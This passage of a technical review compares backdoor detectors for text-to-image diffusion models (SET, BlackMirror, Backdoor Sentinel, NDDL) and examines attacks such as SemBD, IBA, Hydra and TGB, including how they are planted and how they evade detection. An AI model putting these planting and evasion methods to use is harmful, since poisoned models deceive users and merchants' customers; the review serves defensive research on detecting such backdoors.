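S holds the scores QKᵀ/√d, and V again holds what each token contributes. In the earlier example, "monkey" got 76 per cent of one image region's attention. Its share falls to about 35 per cent with λ = 0.2 and rises to almost 100 per cent with λ = 10.

SET then works as follows:

1. Run the first five denoising steps normally and record the cross-attention outputs in selected layers.
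2. Repeat with λ set to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, and calculate the mean squared difference from the normal outputs.
3. Combine the differences into one list and use a small network to turn it into a point in space.
4. Flag the prompt if its point lies too far from the centre of the points for 1,000 ordinary prompts.

If each factor needs its own run, this takes about 30 denoising steps per prompt. Li and colleagues don't report a running time.

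Their calculation for two tokens shows why the response carries information. If the tokens have scores a and b, attention shares p₁ and p₂, and contributions v₁ and v₂, the output changes with λ at the rate

p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

A backdoor can change this rate by changing the scores or the contributions. For scores of 2 and 0, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12. The rate is then 0.21 if the contributions differ by 1, and 0.63 if they differ by 3. Because the rate can go up or down, SET flags unusual distances in any direction.

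Li and colleagues also prove that the average responses of triggered and ordinary prompts differ when λ is close to 1, if their sensitivities to λ differ. They assume this difference in sensitivity and don't show that backdoors must cause it. Even when the averages differ, a detector may not be able to tell individual prompts apart, and SET uses values of λ far from 1. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

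The table shows AUROC on Stable Diffusion 1.4. IBA is a recent attack whose trigger is a sentence structure instead of a particular word.

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, second version | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 5.5 |
| UFID | 37.4 | 99.9 | 28.7 | 49.0 | 13.7 |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 70.8 | 54.9 |
| SET | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 |

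Values far below 50 mean the score separates the prompts in the wrong direction. For example, UFID's 13.7 for IBA means pictures from triggered prompts were usually less alike than those from ordinary prompts. A defender could reverse the test, but only if they already knew the attack.

SET's scores separated IBA prompts well, but its accuracy on them was only 64.9 per cent because the threshold learned from ordinary prompts was in the wrong place. Its accuracy on EvilEdit was 65.1 per cent.

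SET's performance also depended heavily on its settings. Its average AUROC was 61.8 with 800 ordinary training prompts, 95.1 with 1,000, 44.5 with 1,200 and 70.1 with 1,500. It was 42.0 with three denoising steps, 95.1 with five and 68.3 with seven. Li and colleagues say that too few prompts describe normal behaviour poorly, while too many widen the range that counts as normal, but this doesn't explain why AUROC rose again at 1,500. A defender without triggered prompts couldn't tell which settings work, so the results need replication on attacks that weren't used to choose the settings.

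### Comparing the picture with the prompt

SET and NaviT2I need access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service don't have. UFID doesn't need this access, but it compares whole pictures. *BlackMirror* (Li et al.) instead compares the individual things in a picture with those in the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "a dog beside an umbrella on grass" with an invisible trigger that turns dogs into cats. The detector does the following:

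1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt: dog, umbrella, grass.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture five times. Only objects that appear in at least three lists count: cat, umbrella, grass, tree.
3. The comparison finds two new objects, the cat and the tree, and a missing one, the dog.
4. The detector randomly removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, here the umbrella or the grass, and generates five pictures from the variants.
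5. For each suspicious object, the vision-language model answers whether it is in each new picture. The cat keeps appearing, but the tree doesn't, so the detector flags the cat.

The answer in step 5 is a probability, calculated from the model's scores for "yes" and "no":

P(yes) = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

The detector averages P(yes) over the five pictures and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.999. For missing objects, it uses 1 − P(yes) instead. Parallel checks cover unexpected styles and pasted-in patches.

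Such a high threshold suits backdoors that always work. If the cat appeared in only four of the five pictures, the average would be about 0.8 and the detector would miss the backdoor. Step 4 also assumes that the trigger isn't one of the correctly drawn objects. If the word "coffee" added a logo to the corner of an otherwise normal picture of coffee, removing "coffee" would remove the trigger too.

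The table gives detection rates and false-alarm rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5, in that order. NaviT2I and T2IShield had access to the model's internals.

| Attack | BlackMirror | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | 90%, 14% | 80%, 4% | 76%, 52% | 31%, 27% |
| EvilEdit | 86%, 10% | 62%, 18% | 67%, 38% | 43%, 73% |
| Personalised concept | 96%, 0% | 92%, 8% | 74%, 52% | 63%, 67% |
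| Rickrolling, object | 100%, 4% | 94%, 10% | 100%, 60% | 66%, 53% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100%, 28% | 88%, 14% | 83%, 0% | 89%, 27% |
| BadT2I, corner picture | 96%, 16% | 92%, 6% | 84%, 60% | 18%, 36% |
| Rickrolling, style | 100%, 20% | 86%, 8% | 65%, 68% | 32%, 48% |
| BadT2I, style | 96%, 28% | 84%, 6% | 88%, 60% | 4%, 32% |
| Average | 95%, 15% | 85%, 9% | 80%, 49% | 43%, 45% |

BlackMirror was clearly better than UFID, the other detector that works without access to the model. BlackMirror caught more triggers than NaviT2I but raised more false alarms. The paper reports BlackMirror's false-alarm rates for BadT2I and EvilEdit as below 5 per cent in the text, but as 14.29 and 10.34 per cent in the results table.

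These rates are also imprecise, because they appear to come from only about 30 ordinary prompts per attack. Li and colleagues describe 200 prompts per attack, half of them ordinary, but 100 ordinary prompts cannot give a false-alarm rate of 10.34 per cent. That figure fits 3 out of 29, and the 28.12 per cent for VillanDiffusion fits 9 out of 32. With about 30 ordinary prompts, a detector could raise no false alarms in the test and still have a true false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent.

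Without the repeated checking in steps 4 and 5, the average false-alarm rate was 93 per cent, because ordinary pictures nearly always contain something that the prompt doesn't mention. On average, about three suspicious differences per prompt remained to be checked. Most of the computation goes into generating the five extra pictures, which would take 250 denoising steps at 50 steps each.

### Noise that changes too abruptly

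Instead of waiting for the finished picture, a detector can follow the noise estimates as it forms. Wang and colleagues found that these estimates normally change smoothly from one step to the next, but jump at certain steps when a backdoor is active. Their detector measures the change at step t as

TNC(t) = mean squared difference between ε(t) and ε(t − 1)

where ε is the noise estimate. Wang and colleagues calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this change at each step for 500 ordinary prompts. The detector flags a new prompt if the change exceeds μ + kσ at any step it checks.

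The multiplier k ranges from 2.5 at the steps where σ is largest to 6 where σ is smallest. At a step where σ is halfway between these extremes, k is 4.25. If μ is 0.010 and σ is 0.002 at that step, the threshold μ + kσ is 0.0185.

A fixed k would be harder to set, because each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the changes followed a normal distribution, 0.6 per cent of ordinary prompts would exceed a limit of 2.5 standard deviations at any one step, and 17 per cent would exceed it at least once over 30 independent steps. Real steps aren't independent, so these figures are only an illustration. In the tests, the variable threshold performed better on average than the fixed ones.

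The table gives accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The personalised attack uses DreamBooth, an alternative to Textual Inversion.

| Attack | Backdoor Sentinel | NaviT2I | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 93.8% | 91.4% | 50.9% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 91.2% | 74.5% | 58.9% |
| EvilEdit | 74.4% | 63.4% | 54.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.2% | 93.9% | 91.9% |
| Personalised concept | 74.9% | 52.7% | 66.7% |

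The personalised attack disturbs the noise mainly at middle and later steps, but NaviT2I mainly uses the first step. This helps explain why NaviT2I misses the attack.

Wang and colleagues report that detection takes an average of 8.3 denoising steps per prompt, but this figure is probably for prompts that the detector flags early. The detector has to check its whole window, roughly the first 30 of 50 steps, before it can clear an ordinary prompt. Generating the picture requires these steps anyway, so detection adds little computation.

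The detector needs a log of the noise estimates but not the model's weights. It is intended for auditors who get the log from the company running the model, so the result depends on the company supplying a genuine log.

#### What happens when someone tries to evade it

Wang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that penalises abrupt changes in the noise while planting the backdoor:

L_attack = L_backdoor + α Σ ‖ε(t) − ε(t − 1)‖²

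Raising α made the backdoor harder to detect but also made the pictures much worse, with or without the trigger. This is evidence against one simple way of hiding the signal. An attacker could instead penalise only changes that exceed the detector's threshold, which might damage the pictures less.

Changing the guidance strength was an easier way to disrupt detection. The detector performed much worse when its baseline was measured at a strength of 7.5 and the user chose another value, although the trigger still worked every time. Using a separate baseline for each guidance strength solved the problem.

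The suspicious steps also show where to repair the model. Wang and colleagues generated 100 variants of one flagged prompt and retrained the model only at the affected stage of denoising. This took about three minutes on one A100 graphics processor and lowered the average attack success rate from 85 to 1.5 per cent, while FID on ordinary prompts hardly changed. The repair requires correct pictures from a second model that doesn't react to the trigger.

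### Learning what normal generation looks like

A jump in the noise is only one way in which a backdoor can disturb a model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, train a separate network to predict how generation should proceed and flag prompts that depart from the prediction. Their detector, NDDL, works as follows:

1. At each step, summarise the cross-attention, the forming image and the noise estimate in a short list of numbers, r(t). These include how concentrated the attention is and how much the noise has changed.
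2. Using only ordinary prompts, train a network F to predict r(t + 1) from r(t) and the step number.
3. For a new prompt, measure the prediction error at each step and average it over windows of five steps.
4. Flag the prompt if the highest window average exceeds a threshold set from other ordinary prompts.

The short windows keep a brief disturbance from being averaged out over 50 steps. The step number matters because a change that is normal near the end of denoising may be abnormal in the middle.

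Li and colleagues show when this can work. Suppose that F's error on normal behaviour is never more than η, and that the backdoor moves the next state by δ. The prediction error is then at most η for an ordinary prompt and at least ‖δ‖ − η for a triggered one. The two ranges don't overlap if

‖δ‖ > 2η

If η is 0.1, any disturbance larger than 0.2 is certain to stand out. An attacker might avoid detection by keeping every disturbance below 0.2, but Li and colleagues do not report testing an adaptive attack of this kind.

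The tests of NDDL on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. NDDL's accuracy was 96.8 per cent on STEBA, a recent attack that plants backdoors more efficiently, and at least 98 per cent on the other four attacks. NaviT2I reached 79.8 per cent on STEBA. When NDDL used only one of its three kinds of information, its accuracy on BadT2I fell from 99 per cent to between 59 and 64 per cent.

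#### Finding the trigger tokens

Once NDDL has flagged a prompt, it replaces each token in turn with words that carry little meaning, such as "the", "some" or "with". If S is the suspicion score, the contribution of token i is

C(i) = S(original prompt) − median S(prompt with token i replaced)

Suppose a prompt scores 10. If replacing "mignneko" lowers the median score to 2, its contribution is 8, while replacing "sofa" might lower the score only to 9, a contribution of 1. The detector marks every token whose contribution exceeds a threshold. It uses several replacement words because any single one might affect the score for other reasons, and it excludes replacement words that change the scores of ordinary prompts too much.

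On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this method found all the trigger's tokens in 98.8 per cent of prompts with one-token triggers, 96.0 per cent with special characters and 89.2 per cent with whole-sentence triggers. NaviT2I's figures were 96.8, 93.3 and 81.5 per cent.

The method should have more difficulty if the trigger appears twice, because replacing one copy leaves the other active. It also takes a lot of computation. Trying nine replacements for each word in a ten-word prompt requires up to 90 partial generations, though only after the prompt has been flagged.

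### The same detector in different studies

The four studies from 2026 disagree about how well the earlier detectors work. The table compares the detectors' accuracy on EvilEdit. The figures for BlackMirror are calculated from its detection and false-alarm rates. Where a study tested two versions of T2IShield, the table gives the figure for the better one.

| Study | Model | T2IShield | NaviT2I | The study's own detector |
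|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, SET | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49.7% | 61.2% | 65.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, Backdoor Sentinel | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51.0% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| Li and colleagues, BlackMirror | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 34.8% | 72.0% | 87.7% |
| Li and colleagues, NDDL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 85.3% | 94.8% | 98.5% |

Every detector looks much better in the NDDL study. The model version doesn't explain this, because Wang and colleagues also tested NaviT2I on version 1.5 and got 66.1 per cent. The NDDL study used prompts from DiffusionDB, which were written by users of image generators, while the other studies used photo captions or prompts written like them. This may have made the triggers easier to separate, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

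Detection studies also differ on where to find the signal. Wang and colleagues detected BadT2I with 93.8 per cent accuracy from changes in the noise alone, and found that the attack acts early in denoising. The noise-only version of NDDL reached 58.7 per cent on the same kind of attack, and the full version performed worst in the early steps. The detectors process the noise differently, so both results could be correct, but neither study establishes a signature that all detectors should measure.

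Each of the four studies ranked its own detector best or nearly best on average among methods with the same access. An independent test of all four detectors on the same poisoned models and prompts would be much better evidence than these separate rankings.

### Do the results extend to newer generators?

| Detector | What it needs | Models in these studies | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Attention weights | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL | 50 steps |
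| UFID | Pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, XL and 3.5; PixArt-α | 200 steps |
| NaviT2I | Activations | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, XL, 3 Medium and 3.5; PixArt-α | About 7 steps |
| SET | Attention scores and outputs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 only | Not reported |
| BlackMirror | Pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.5 only | 5 extra pictures and questions about them |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Noise log | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, XL and 3 Medium | 8.3 steps on average |
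| NDDL | Attention, forming image and noise | Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3.5; PixArt-α | Not reported |

Detection was generally less accurate on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α, which use transformers instead of the older type of image network. NDDL reached 91.2 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 92.3 per cent on PixArt-α, compared with 98.2 per cent against Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Rickrolling was the only attack tested on version 3.5, so the result doesn't show how well NDDL would detect a backdoor in the image network of such a model.

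Backdoor Sentinel's average accuracy was 83.5 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 78.5 per cent on XL. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium doesn't predict noise directly, so Wang and colleagues had to measure changes in the image as it formed instead. They tested only BadT2I on this model, and accuracy fell to 76.7 per cent for the one-token trigger and 85.4 per cent for the sentence trigger. NaviT2I was no better than guessing on the same model, although the NDDL study reports 83.8 per cent accuracy for it on version 3.5 with Rickrolling.

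BlackMirror should be the easiest to apply to a new generator, because it needs only prompts and images. SET scales cross-attention, so it would need more adaptation for models that process text and image tokens in one sequence, which have no separate cross-attention. None of the four studies tested FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image.

### Why most alarms would be false

In these tests, about half of the prompts contained a trigger, but in ordinary use triggers would be extremely rare.

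Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of which contain a trigger, and its detector has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The detector catches 90 of the 100 triggers, but it also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary prompts. Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms, or about 0.2 per cent, are real.

The same calculation with the average rates from the BlackMirror study gives:

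| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | 95 | 150,885 | 0.06% |
| NaviT2I | 85 | 92,691 | 0.09% |

A detector that catches 90 per cent of triggered prompts would have to raise false alarms on only about 0.009 per cent of ordinary prompts, or one in 11,000, for half of its alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low would take a test of some 33,000 ordinary prompts with no false alarms, because a detector that raises none on n prompts could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). The NDDL tests used 1,000 ordinary prompts, so they could show at best that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, false alarms would outnumber real ones by more than 30 to 1.

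In their main comparisons, none of the four studies reports detection rates at a fixed low false-alarm rate, such as the 1 per cent that Wen and colleagues used for memorised prompts. BlackMirror reports false-alarm rates at its chosen threshold. The other three report accuracy and AUROC, which don't determine the false-alarm rate. For example, NDDL's accuracy of 91.2 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is compatible with any false-alarm rate from 0 to 17.6 per cent.

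A service could run a detector that needs little compute on every prompt, and one that needs more only on the prompts the first flags. If both had the rates in the first example and made independent errors, there would be 81 real alarms and about 2,500 false ones left, so 3 per cent of alarms would be real. Unusual but innocent prompts may set off both detectors, which would make the improvement smaller.

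A much larger share of alarms are real when investigators already have reason to suspect the prompts. If an investigator checks 1,000 prompts from a tool suspected of inserting triggers, and 100 of them contain one, the same detector raises 90 real alarms and 45 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms are real.

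## What does a planted trigger lose when it is made harder to detect?

An exact string, such as the nonsense word "brindlewop", makes a reliable trigger that almost nobody types by accident, but a defender can search for it. If the trigger is a single entry in CLIP's vocabulary, 49,152 test prompts are enough to include it. A trigger defined by its meaning is much harder to search for. With 100 options each for the subject, the action, the object and the place, there are 100 million possible scenes, and people can describe each one in many ways. However, people who don't know about the trigger may activate it by accident when they describe that scene or one close to it.

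The false trigger rate, measured on prompts without the full trigger, shows how broad a trigger is. But a broad trigger can still have a low rate if all the test prompts are very different from it.

### SemBD: a meaning as the trigger

Chen and colleagues presented SemBD, a semantic backdoor, at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. One of its triggers, "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly", makes the model draw an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. Paraphrases such as "Outside in the yard, a cat pursued a butterfly" have the same effect.

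The attack leaves the text encoder alone and edits the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention. Leaving out some weighting factors, it minimises

L = Σ ‖W′e(trigger) − We(target)‖² + λ Σ ‖W′e(part) − We(part)‖²

As in the formula for EvilEdit, W′ is the edited version of a matrix W, and e stands for embeddings. The first sum covers 11 paraphrases of the trigger and moves them towards the target. The second covers fragments of those paraphrases, such as "the cat in the yard", and penalises any change in how the model handles them. λ sets the strength of this penalty.

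On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SemBD succeeded on all 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5. Its success rate over five trigger-target pairs averaged 99.9 per cent on that model and 99.6 per cent on the larger SDXL. With only a few training paraphrases, it was low or unstable.

Chen and colleagues explain the success on new paraphrases with an inequality:

‖W′e₁ − W′e₂‖ ≤ ‖W′‖ ‖e₁ − e₂‖

The edited matrix must give similar keys or values to any two texts with similar embeddings, whether or not they mean the same thing. This lets paraphrases of the trigger activate the backdoor, but it can also make the backdoor respond to the wrong scene.

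### How often do incomplete prompts activate it?

Without the penalty, incomplete prompts activated the backdoor 77.78 per cent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At the chosen setting, λ = 0.5, the rate was 3.04 per cent and the attack still always succeeded.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False triggers, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.78% | 27.93% | 3.04% | 7.29% | 1.22% | 1.22% | 0.30% |
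| False triggers, SDXL | 80.85% | 29.79% | 5.72% | 1.82% | 3.65% | 10.33% | 10.03% |
| Success, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.04% | 98.00% | 95.86% |
| Success, SDXL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.55% | 94.90% | 72.56% | 84.74% |

A stronger penalty lowers the success rate because the fragments share words with the full trigger, and the same matrices must move the trigger while leaving the fragments in place. On SDXL, the strongest penalties made both measures worse. The rates also jump between neighbouring settings. Most rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 329, so 3.04 per cent was probably 10 prompts, and differences of a point or two may be chance.

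These rates probably make the trigger look narrower than it is, because the test prompts came from the same kind of fragments that the penalty uses in training. Chen and colleagues also tested complete new sentences that lacked one or more elements, which are closer to what people type.

| What is missing or changed | Example | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
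| Action | "The cat near the backyard is with a tiny butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements | "A kitty is in the garden" | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Similar scene | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Everything | Unrelated captions | 0.0% | 0.0% |

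When one element of the trigger was missing, the false trigger rate averaged 10.6 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20.3 per cent on SDXL, more than three times the rates for fragments. The object, a butterfly, mattered most, since the backdoor rarely activated without it.

Chen and colleagues say that false activations generally become rarer as prompts become less similar to the trigger, but CLIP similarity poorly predicts which prompts will activate the backdoor. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts missing the object, the scene or two elements had almost the same average similarity to the trigger (0.72 to 0.73). The backdoor was activated by 3.0 per cent of prompts missing the object, 17.8 per cent of those missing the scene and 0 per cent of those missing two elements.

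The breadth makes a defender's search slightly easier. In the example with 100 million scenes, leaving out the place reduces the number of combinations to a million. If each wording without a place independently has a 17.8 per cent chance of activating the backdoor, ten wordings of the right combination have an 86 per cent chance of activating it at least once. Trying ten wordings of every combination would take 10 million pictures instead of 100 million, which is still impractical.

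### Which part of the design evades the detectors?

Chen and colleagues tested SemBD against NaviT2I, UFID and both versions of T2IShield. The table shows how often each detector flagged triggered prompts and how often it flagged prompts on an unaltered model. The last column gives results for EvilEdit, whose trigger is a word.

| Detector | Unaltered model | SemBD | SemBD with one target object | EvilEdit |
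|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.76% | 12.00% | 34.0% | 22.19% |
| UFID | 18.65% | 20.05% | 15.7% | 37.00% |
| T2IShield, norm version | 11.41% | 25.80% | 100% | 35.20% |
| T2IShield, covariance version | 5.39% | 2.00% | 98.0% | 10.80% |

NaviT2I and UFID flagged SemBD prompts barely more often than prompts on a model with no backdoor, so their alarms were of almost no use in detecting the backdoor. The norm version of T2IShield gave a weak and unstable signal. It raised more than twice as many alarms as on the unaltered model, but its detection rate ranged from 12.0 to 36.4 per cent across six random seeds.

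SemBD evades T2IShield mainly because its target contains several things, such as an astronaut, a horse and a backpack, which spread the attention over more of the picture. When the target was a single object, both versions of T2IShield caught at least 98 per cent of triggered prompts, even though the trigger was still semantic. The published accuracies imply that, in that test, the false-alarm rate was about 39 per cent for the norm version and 22 per cent for the covariance version, too high for either to be practical on ordinary traffic.

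EvilEdit succeeded 100 per cent of the time in the same study, so it is also a useful comparison. In a test with equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts, the four detectors' accuracy was 46 to 56 per cent on EvilEdit and 40 to 57 per cent on SemBD. An attacker who only wanted to evade these detectors would therefore gain little by using a meaning instead of a word as the trigger. A meaning has the advantage of being harder to find by listing candidate triggers, but Chen and colleagues did not test this directly.

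Spreading the target over several objects also makes the attack easier for users to notice. Someone who asks for a cat and gets an astronaut will notice the mistake, but might miss a single swapped object. SemBD also changes ordinary pictures more than EvilEdit does. On LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look (0 means identical), pictures from the altered and unaltered models differed by 0.33 for SemBD and 0.19 for EvilEdit. This difference did not show up in FID, which was slightly better for SemBD than for the unaltered model. A defender with a trusted copy of the original model could compare the pictures directly.

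The backdoor is durable, though. Its success rate stayed above 90 per cent when Chen and colleagues trained the model further on clean data, and was 97 per cent after they pruned (removed) 30 per cent of the model's weights. Pruning half of the weights disabled the backdoor but also roughly doubled FID.

SemBD's low detection rates may not extend to newer detectors. All the detectors in the study are older than SemBD, and the main comparisons for three detectors from 2026 (SET, BlackMirror and Backdoor Sentinel) don't include SemBD. BlackMirror looks for objects that don't match the prompt, so it should easily find an astronaut in place of a cat.

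### IBA: a sentence structure as the trigger

A trigger can also be a grammatical pattern. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, counted the sentence structures in prompts from real users and chose a rare one: determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. "The man in the suit walks toward office" fits this pattern. Any word can be replaced with another of the same part of speech, but adding or removing a word breaks the trigger.

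IBA, as they call the attack, alters the text encoder. Two parts of its training make it harder to detect:

- **Near misses.** Zhang and colleagues swapped, added or deleted words in triggered prompts and trained the encoder to treat the results normally.
- **An attention penalty.** They penalised differences between the attention maps of triggered and ordinary prompts.

The near misses make the trigger so fragile that most variants of an IBA prompt no longer contain it, so UFID's comparison of prompt variants usually fails. Without the near misses, the attack succeeded every time, but UFID also detected it every time, and some ordinary prompts activated the backdoor. With them, the attack's success rate fell to 97.5 per cent and UFID's detection rate fell to 14.5 per cent. A narrow trigger is therefore harder for UFID to detect, even though it is easier to find by search. Because the trigger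 is fragile, a user who adds one adjective gets a normal picture.

The norm version of T2IShield detected nearly every triggered prompt without the attention penalty, but missed nearly all of them with a small penalty. Larger penalties made the attack less successful and easier to detect.

When Chen and colleagues ran IBA, it did much worse than in the original study. The table gives the unaltered model's value in brackets.

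| Measure | Original IBA study | SemBD study |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 97.5% | 66.2% |
| FID on ordinary prompts | 20.82 (19.08) | 48.70 (24.49) |
| T2IShield, norm version | 3.0% (9.64%) | 4.0% (11.41%) |
| T2IShield, covariance version | 0.5% (6.34%) | 0.2% (5.39%) |
| UFID | 0.75% (15.42%) | 25.7% (18.65%) |
| NaviT2I | Not tested | 82.95% (9.76%) |

The studies agree that T2IShield fails, but disagree on how much the attack damages the model. In the SemBD study, ordinary pictures also matched their prompts much less well, with CLIP similarity falling from 26.44 to 15.85. The results may differ because IBA is sensitive to its settings. In the original study, increasing the share of triggered prompts in the training data from 40 to 50 per cent raised FID from about 21 to 59.8. That study also reports UFID detection rates of 0.75 per cent in the main comparison and 14.5 per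 cent in the test of near misses, without explaining the difference.

NaviT2I flagged 82.95 per cent of IBA's triggered prompts, and Chen and colleagues describe IBA as highly detectable with it. But they also report an accuracy of 49.5 per cent on equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts. If both figures come from the same test conditions, NaviT2I also flagged about 84 per cent of the ordinary prompts, which means it was reacting to a damaged encoder rather than to the trigger. An auditor might still find this useful, because flags on most ordinary prompts are a reason to inspect the model more closely.

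T2IShield flagged IBA's triggered prompts less often than ordinary prompts on the unaltered model, because the attention penalty had made the triggered prompts look unusually normal. A detector such as SET, which Li and colleagues designed to flag deviations in either direction, can use this as a signal.

### Hydra: a rare word that affects only one subject

A trigger can also require a particular word together with a particular subject. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, used rare words that work only in front of their assigned subjects. For example, "a photo of sunglass" gives sunglasses, but adding the trigger word gives a sandwich. Because each word has no effect in front of other subjects, one model can hold hundreds of such triggers.

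The links interfere with each other. To limit this, Hydra searches a list of rare words for ones that move the subject towards its target without disturbing other prompts. It also adds trigger words to ordinary training captions but keeps the normal pictures, so that a trigger word alone doesn't activate the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues simulated eight attackers who altered Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another and planted 500 links between triggers and targets in total. On prompts from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, human judges found that 97.5 per cent of triggered pictures showed the target and 96.6 per cent of ordinary pictures matched their prompts. FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, rose only from 18.7 to 20.1. With EvilEdit, success fell from 78.3 per cent for 50 links to 25.8 per cent for 500. But the published figures for EvilEdit are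 identical for all three image collections, which suggests a copying error.

Choosing the trigger words carefully mattered mostly for ordinary prompts. With 50 links and random rare words, the attack still succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time, but only 45.3 per cent of ordinary pictures matched their prompts, compared with 98.3 per cent for the full method. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, even the full method reduced the share of matching pictures from 97.8 to 62.5 per cent with 50 links. With 500 links, the share was 91.6 per cent, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why more links did less damage.

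They tested detection with T2IShield and DAA, which follows how attention changes over the denoising steps. Their measure was F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × real alarms / (2 × real alarms + false alarms + missed triggers)

| Detector | LAION | COCO (photo captions) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm version | 8.2% | 9.3% | 15.5% |
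| T2IShield, covariance version | 16.6% | 21.9% | 32.1% |
| DAA, independent tokens | 30.8% | 31.5% | 66.2% |
| DAA, linked tokens | 20.4% | 21.9% | 46.4% |

Even the highest F1, 66.2 per cent, may be no better than flagging every prompt, which would score 66.7 per cent if half of the test prompts contained triggers.

Wang and colleagues show example pictures in which the wrong trigger word has no effect, but don't report a false trigger rate. They did not test NaviT2I, which checks tokens one at a time and so seems well suited to finding Hydra's single rare word. A person reading the prompt could also notice the word.

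### TGB: words that people already use

An attacker doesn't have to get the trigger into a prompt if it is a word users already type. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack a text-guided backdoor (TGB). For example, a dishonest merchant could train a product search so that any query with "T-shirt" returns a product the merchant wants to sell.

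The tests of TGB on CLIP covered two tasks. In composed image retrieval, a user supplies a picture and a text that describes how the result should differ from it. The triggers were "flower" in a collection of everyday photographs and "red" in a fashion collection, and the target for both was a picture of Hello Kitty. In the other task, answering questions about medical images, the trigger was "gray" and the target was the answer "not-seen". The table shows how often the target appeared in the first 10 results for the photographs, in the first 50 for the fashion pictures, and as the answer to the medical questions.

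| Change to the training data | "flower" | "red" | "gray" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Relabel every example that contains the word | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Relabel 50–60% of those examples | 82.7% | 69.4% | 46.5% |
| Add altered copies of other examples | 65.3% | 32.9% | Not tested |
| Add examples with texts written by ChatGPT | 4.1% | 0.6% | Not tested |

A common word is a weaker trigger when unaltered examples of it remain in the training data, because the model learns the word's normal meaning from them. An attacker who can relabel all the examples avoids this problem, and there may be few to relabel, since only 116 of the 28,225 photograph examples contained "flower". An attacker who can only add data has to overcome the effect of the unaltered examples. In that case, the way the added examples were written also mattered, since the ChatGPT texts had little effect.

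#### Too much success

A trigger that always works on a common word is easy to notice. "Red" appeared in 491 of the 6,016 fashion queries in the test data. After full relabelling, Hello Kitty was among the first 10 results for 97.8 per cent of those 491 queries, or about one in 12 of all queries.

The usual measures miss this harm. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack barely affected ordinary performance, but they excluded every query that contained the trigger word. On the photographs, the share of the remaining searches with the right image in the first 10 results fell from 82.0 to 81.4 per cent after full relabelling. The false trigger rate also misses the harm, because it counts an innocent search for a red dress as a use of the trigger.

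To stay unnoticed, the attacker may want the backdoor to work only some of the time. Zhang and colleagues adjust this by slightly changing the pictures in the poisoned training examples. For each picture x with text t and target y, they search for a change δ within an image budget ε that lowers or raises the training error L(f(x + δ, t), y), where f is the model:

- **Lowering the error weakens the backdoor.** The altered picture already leads the model to the target, so it has little reason to learn from the trigger word.
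- **Raising the error strengthens the backdoor.** The picture becomes less useful, so the model has to rely more on the word.

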